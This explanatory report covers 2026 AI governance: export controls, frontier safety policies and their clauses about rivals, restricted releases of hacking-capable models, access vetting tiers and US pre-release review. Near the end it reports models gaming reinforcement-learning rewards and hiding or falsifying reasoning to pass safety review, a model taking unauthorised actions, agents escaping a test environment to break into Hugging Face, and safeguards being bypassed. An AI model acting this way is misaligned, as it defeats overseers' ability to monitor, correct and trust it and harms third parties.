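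One part took effect immediately and requires companies, until the final rules arrive, to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's social-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The comment period closed on 15 November. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

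## Company safety thresholds and their clauses about rivals, 2023 to 2026

Export rules limit where a developer may send a model, but they don't determine whether the model is too dangerous to release at all. Since late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety policies, AI companies have mostly answered that question with their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. Each company describes the capabilities it would not release without extra protection. Some also describe what they may do if a competitor releases such a capability without that protection.

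### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only very large harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. For each field, it describes what a model must be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical".

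Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because attackers may find ways around refusals. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results and any other evidence. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask experts to investigate further.

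If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users or admitting only trusted customers. The group then advises whether these reduce the risk enough for release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

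OpenAI has since added steps before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a model for practical work and another before the public can. Everyone who can stop a release still works for OpenAI or sits on its board. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

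### Cyber attack at "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must protect such a model's weights against theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. It must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before many employees use it.

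A model reaches the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The High threshold mainly restricts release, while Critical also restricts training. Under Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

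OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking puzzles, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model might be High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

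A puzzle score cannot show whether a model has "removed a bottleneck". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it replaced them. OpenAI has partly dealt with the vagueness by taking precautions when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level. It had prepared less for the Critical level. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra warning, still described the revision as planned.

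### What each company would do about a careless rival

OpenAI's clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field. It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

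Anthropic described version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Under a similar clause in a footnote, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

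In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and puts its commitments about competitors in an appendix. Anthropic would still delay development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant, but Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for one company to promise to stop while its competitors pressed ahead.

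thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now put no trust in any laboratory's safety commitments. One commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic's commitment had depended all along on other companies making similar ones, it could have written that into the policy. The old footnote weakens this complaint a little, since the commitment did have an exception.

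Still, the change is large. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless a rival had done something specific and dangerous, while the new one lets it continue unless it is well ahead. In a close race, no developer stays well ahead for long. OpenAI, for example, nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack within weeks.

Anthropic still showed restraint under its weaker promise. In late November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* quotes the company's chief executive as calling this a precaution that no security incident had prompted. Outsiders could not have counted on the delay, however, because he could equally have decided to go ahead.

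In version 2.0 of its safety framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It presented some protections as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little for society unless every relevant developer adopted them. Google has revised the framework twice since then, most recently in April 2026.

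Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1, placed a model at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a capability that competitors already offered might not count. The renamed second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack, which is easier to meet than the earlier test when other models can do the same. Meta also removed the words "we will stop development" from the sentence about critical risks it cannot reduce, leaving a reference to a table of measures.

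| Policy | Trigger | Permitted relaxation | Conditions | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards required in that field | OpenAI confirms the facts, adds no meaningful risk and stays stricter than the rival | Acknowledge the change and share supporting information |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower the required safeguards | Anthropic's added risk is small | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the government to act |
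| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue where the old policy required a pause | Anthropic judges its own lead and the risk | General risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Leave its own measures unadopted | None specific to rivals | None specific to rivals |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Existing tools or models already make the attack possible | Treat the model as below the critical level | The model does not "uniquely enable" the attack | None specific to rivals |

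OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking its clause about them. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this factor changed the outcome, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

OpenAI measures some dangers against a fixed baseline. It rates a model High in biology if the model gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 therefore cannot stop a capability from counting as High, although it may lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. Under the marginal-risk test, each release can raise the baseline for judging the next, and a fixed baseline partly avoids this problem.

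### Two companies with identical clauses

A hypothetical example illustrates the case for these clauses. Suppose company A blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests, and its rival B, with an equally capable model, blocks 85 per cent. A determined attacker will use B's model, so A's extra strictness prevents little harm. It also obstructs some legitimate customers, who may move to B. If enough customers leave, B ends up with more of the market and more money for its next model. Anthropic made much the same argument for version 3.0, warning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

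Suppose both companies have a clause like OpenAI's, and each may reduce its blocking rate to one percentage point above the other's. If both can measure these rates accurately, A may go down to 86 per cent. B cannot use its own clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above A. The rates would fall no further, although a third company that blocked only 40 per cent of harmful requests would allow both to drop to 41 per cent.

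The result is very different if each company underestimates the other's safeguards. Suppose both start at 95 per cent and neither does anything wrong. Each rates the other's safeguards six points too low because it can test whether the other's model refuses a request, but can't see how well the other monitors its users or bans accounts.

| Move | Rival's real rate | Rate the company sees | Company's new rate | Harmful requests that get through the weaker model |
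|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Both at 95% | 5% |
| A moves | 95% | 89% | 90% | 10% |
| B moves | 90% | 84% | 85% | 15% |
| A moves | 85% | 79% | 80% | 20% |
| B moves | 80% | 74% | 75% | 25% |

Each move makes the company the weaker of the two, though it believes it is still the stricter. It also believes it has added no risk, because attackers would choose the other model anyway. The rates fall because the six-point error is larger than the one-point margin. If the clause required a six-point margin, both companies would stay at 95 per cent.

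These clauses make one company's precautions depend on how well it can judge another's safeguards, whereas in the early race models each team simply chose its own precautions. OpenAI has admitted that such judgments are difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, although this hurt its competitive position. Outsiders can observe a released product more easily than training, but monitoring is largely hidden in both cases.

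The public is less able to check a company's claim that a rival's safeguards are weak, because proof would often include working instructions for getting past them, which nobody should publish. The company making the claim also stands to gain from it, and its rival could make the same claim in return. An independent tester could give both models the same tests and report only the scores. In September 2026, six companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord. Those auditors might do this testing, but none of the clauses in the table requires it.

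Removing the clauses would not necessarily make the companies stricter, since each can rewrite its whole policy under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A clause with conditions at least lets critics check the company's behaviour against them. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote are better than a general condition about being in the lead because they name a specific act by a rival and require a public announcement.

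### What European and Californian law add

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, explain why the criteria are adequate, and hold back any model that does not meet them. They give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and explain any later changes.

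A signatory to the code could mention a reckless competitor in its reasoning, but it would still have to justify the risk from its own model to a regulator. The code is therefore stricter than most of the company clauses, which leave that judgement to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

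California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies decide what level of safety to meet. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework.

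SB 53 does not prohibit clauses about rivals. A company that lowered its safeguards under such a clause would still be following its framework if it met the clause's conditions, but it could be liable if it falsely claimed to have met them. A company with a vague clause therefore faces less legal risk than one with precise conditions, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to write vague clauses.

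In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, weaker, and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow that framework rather than the policy, the company could depart from the policy without necessarily breaking the law.

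### Research withheld for commercial reasons

Companies also hold back research that has no connection to a danger threshold. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince more staff before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its work on the transformer today. Google researchers described that design in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it, including those of Google's competitors.

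An employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which it feared would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it suppressed work on security flaws and said it used responsible disclosure. Google said its researchers could still publish and contribute to the field.

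Developers' commercial and safety reasons for withholding information often overlap. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. The same information can be sensitive for both reasons. For example, a cheaper way to train a model helps both competitors and anyone who wants to build a dangerous one.

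Outsiders can get some idea of why a developer is keeping something secret from what would end the secrecy and who can see the material in the meantime. Researchers who withhold a software flaw usually publish it once users have a fix. A six-month embargo on every strategic paper is not tied to a defence in this way, and it looks more like a way to keep a product ahead. The scientists who redesigned toxins to test DNA screening gave the sensitive data to a custodian that grants access to qualified researchers. A company worried mainly about misuse could do something similar, or at least show the material to government testers.

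Unflattering results are another clue to why a company withholds research. A paper showing that Gemini is less safe than a rival gives attackers little help and could help customers and regulators a good deal, so safety is a poor reason for blocking it. The effect on sales is a weaker clue. A safety motive is more believable when a company delays a finished product, which loses it sales, than when it keeps a training method secret, which usually protects them.

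SB 53 makes some decisions to withhold information easier to check. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public from its published safety documents. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, goes further than this by providing for outside review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer who can read the removed passages can judge whether the stated reason applies to them. These arrangements do not cover ordinary research papers, so a scientist whose paper the company has stopped may be the only person able to object.

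## Models released only to selected users in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 but published a long system card for it, the company's first for a model that ordinary customers could not buy. Outsiders can therefore follow Anthropic's reasoning more closely than they usually can when a developer withholds a model, but they have to take many of the test results on trust.

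### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic saw early in training that the model was likely to be unusually capable. Before letting employees use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour in case it damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this with a model before. The extent of the model's hacking skills became clear in the following weeks of testing.

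In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step gives an attacker full control of the program. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets, while two earlier Anthropic models each reached the third step once and got no further. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a working attack the next morning.

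Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was concerned mainly about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into components and join them into a complete attack, more than about the flaws themselves. Few people can do this, which had limited how many flaws criminals could use.

Anthropic was less worried about the catastrophes that its safety policy covers. It was substantially uncertain, but thought the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone.

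Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software to see what breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but developers now rely on them to find flaws first. Carlini and colleagues see the danger in the period before defenders have adjusted, when a careless release could give attackers the advantage.

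In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi calls the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which published the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day. But thezvi is right that the evidence was very different. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with a text generator, while Anthropic already had thousands of real flaws and working attacks.

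### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and testing their own networks. Classifiers monitored how they used it, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card (*Section 3*). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs through the operating system OpenBSD and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The full $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size.

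Restricting access to the model hindered safety testing. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards and studies how people try to misuse its products. It had to do both with its public models because so few people could use the restricted one.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites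 a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

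Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and there the repairs went much more slowly.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

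About 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were less than 90 days old and that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. It also conceded that its reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. It put the average repair time at two weeks, but that figure leaves out the slowest repairs if it counts only completed ones. By November, about 12 per cent of reported flaws of all severities had been repaired, though many of the reports were recent.

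Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model that anyone could buy. Early access seems to help most when the organisation that gets the model can also change the code.

### Whether other models could do the same

Some security specialists doubted that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. He also found it odd that there were so many findings and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

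The security company AISLE tested smaller and cheaper models, including open-weight ones, on pieces of code from the published examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It reported that many of these models recognised the flaws, and concluded that the software built around a model matters more than the model.

The main reply is that AISLE had already found the right piece of code for the small models. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a flaw. A small model that detects the flaw nine times out of ten, but also flags 5 per cent of the sound functions, will produce about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check each one. When people checked the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, about nine in ten were real.

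The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many models on general sale could find large numbers of flaws. It claimed that the withheld model was better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is a poor test of either ability. If Anthropic is right, withholding the model did little to stop attackers from finding simpler flaws, but more to stop them from turning difficult ones into attacks.

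AISI's tests come closer to measuring a whole attack. The institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in two of ten attempts in April and three of ten in May, matching Mythos Preview's score. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since two models each with a 25 per cent chance of success would get different scores about four times in five. But Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's second simulated network, so how long it led depends on the test.

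On 2 June, more than a month after the first GPT-5.5 result, Anthropic still expected "many other AI companies" to take six to 12 months to have models of this class. That forecast was about many companies, so one rival getting there early does not contradict it.

### One model under two names

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. On 2 June it still described those safeguards as undeveloped. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos-class model, on general sale.

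Only a week earlier, Anthropic had called developing the safeguards a major challenge and said that they needed to be both strong and precise. It seems to have given up some of the precision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would pass on some legitimate security work too.

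Organisations already approved for Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both products in response to a White House directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). It later restored them.

Anthropic has kept the pairing in newer versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6 per cent and the restricted one 75.3 per cent, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. The public loses very little on that test, but security researchers lose much more because the safeguards block their work.

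The pairing also gives attackers another way to get the capability. To misuse Mythos Preview in April, an outsider had to steal an approved account or get into the programme by deceit. Anyone can buy access to Fable, and a customer who gets past its safeguards reaches the same capability that approved users have. The developer can watch for such attempts and close accounts, but it now has to do this for a very large number of customers.

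In August Anthropic added an intermediate form of access, in which a customer gets only the results of the model's work. For example, a security product might run Mythos 5 in the background and return a list of suggested patches. The customer never writes instructions to the model, so cannot ask it for an attack, but a patch still shows its reader where the flaw is. Anthropic's own scanning product is for code the customer owns. Anyone may copy open-source code, however, so for that code ownership is little help in judging who is asking or why. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar scheme, in which approved partners build OpenAI's models into security products and services.

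### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI moved from selected users to the public much faster. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking functions.

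A few days' head start is too short to repair much software, so protection had to come almost entirely from the uses OpenAI blocked. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that public users could ask Astra for defensive help, such as reviewing code for flaws, but not for exploits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

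OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to talk it out of its restrictions, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may yield only a fragment of an attack. Even so, a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent attacker, so developers also need to notice repeated attempts and act on them.

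Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. By then, each of the three leading American developers had initially limited at least one major release in 2026 to selected users.

### Who gets in

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers before Astra. IT Brief New Zealand reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised models, was mainly more willing to answer security questions than the ordinary version, and that its users faced stricter checks and monitoring. In August OpenAI divided its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to be more capable as well (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers in October.

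| Tier | Who may apply | What the tier allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Photo identity document and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Proof of earlier security work; background checks on staff |
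| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Individual review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals, on some models | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Companies | Advanced security assessments, with access to specialised models | Approval of the company; a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

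The access tier OpenAI requires depends on the strength of the model. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but normally get the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6 Astra. Users need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers with access to GPT-6 Cyber can use it only from approved internet addresses.

Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference in all its tiers. OpenAI's users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. To catch violations, Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. This is awkward for companies whose requests describe weaknesses in their own defences. Anthropic lets some customers with an existing exemption opt out, and is preparing a system that would let customers store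 the records themselves.

An identity check can establish who an applicant is, but not what that person will do later or whether someone will steal the account. The physical key protects against account theft, because a criminal who learns the password still cannot log in without the key. OpenAI can withdraw access from individuals who remove the key from their accounts. It has also had to remove some people from Daybreak Blue and ask them to reapply because of a technical fault in its identity verification process.

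### Those left outside

About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. Anthropic said it had started where each repair protects the most people. This is reasonable for shared software. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the clinic isn't part of Project Glasswing. But this approach doesn't help the clinic with its own badly configured network or with an obscure program that no partner maintains.

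The later tiers are open to many more people. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, and the company aims to decide within two days. The stronger tiers still favour established firms. A small testing company without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These are sensible checks against criminals who invent a company to gain access, but they also exclude honest new companies. Individuals cannot apply for the stronger tiers, though some of the best people at finding flaws work alone.

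Other countries have a different worry, which is that somebody else can end their access. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government, so an electricity company in Europe or Asia that wants to test its grid this way may depend on American officials. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing further abroad, but foreign governments that take part still face the risk of losing access.

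Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers" in the security industry, because a company with access can build products that its competitors can't match. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were launch partners. Anthropic had a good reason to include them, since they protect many customers, but this put rivals without access at a disadvantage.

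Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be better placed to run large security projects of this kind, but it was still choosing the users itself at the end of the year. It published its criteria in October, so applicants could at least prepare for them and critics could check them. OpenAI's criteria are looser, and include an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Its support staff cannot overturn a rejection at the identity check or explain the checks behind it. The biologists who restricted access to their redesigned toxins in 2025 gave the material to an outside custodian, which would be harder for a software company to do with a model that it also sells.

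Selective access also brings developers money and publicity. Anthropic can point to its donations, a further $35 million in credits for open-source security, and the sales it lost by waiting, but credits cost a company less than their face value and introduce new customers to the product. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, which makes it affordable for more defenders and brings Anthropic more business. None of this proves that the safety motive was false, but it does mean that a developer has little financial reason to end the arrangement, even after the danger that justified it has passed.

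### Models that stay inside

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. Limiting access to trusted users would have done little to reduce this risk, because the model could take unauthorised actions even when a well-meaning customer was using it. OpenAI seems to have skipped that version, since its list of models for Daybreak includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

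Some people in the industry want to go further. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. One proposal was to use the most advanced models only inside the companies. Another was to stop training new ones.

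They were concerned about control. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers had caught some of this cheating by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, a model could pass a safety review without being safe. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to judge how common this is or how many employees share the worry.

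Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. Unreleased models had caused some of the summer's worst incidents, including one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A developer's own staff give a new model access to code, computers and sometimes the internet long before any customer sees it, so Anthropic had reviewed Mythos Preview for a day before its employees could use it. Thieves may also steal an unreleased model's weights.

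Keeping a model in-house doesn't slow a race between developers either, if the company uses it to build its next model. It may even lengthen the company's lead, because rivals cannot study the model's answers or hire customers who have used it. Outsiders would also know less about what was coming. They have learned of some recent advances only because the companies chose to announce them. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

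OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its recent training delay and repeated that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Some of those involved favour keeping the strongest models internal and selling products that use them for business, science and mathematics. This approach, similar to how Anthropic already offers Mythos through security tools, would make deliberate misuse harder. But researchers quoted in a Business Today summary warned that testing and using the models internally would still carry risks because the company's employees would be running them.

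## Government control of model releases in 2026

The companies chose most of these arrangements themselves, but from June 2026 the American government also influenced who could use a new model and when. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to officials before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

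### Executive Order 14409

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

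- ask the government whether a model it is developing would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get the model early.

If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and officials use the full 30 days, the first partners get the model on 1 October. The public gets it later, on a date the order does not set.

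Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could greatly help someone make a pathogen could fall outside the order. Testing for a capability is still more precise than counting the operations used in training, the method the AI Diffusion Rule used. But because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model will be covered.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. It collects software flaws for spying, so early access to a model that finds them would be useful to the agency whatever it concluded about the model's safety. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use but leaves the details to the framework.

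Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorising it. The review therefore depends on developers agreeing to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of the models on federal computers could attract thieves.

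### The export order on Anthropic

Officials tested Fable 5 and approved its release before it went on sale on 9 June, according to a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Amazon then warned the government about a way around the model's safeguards. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

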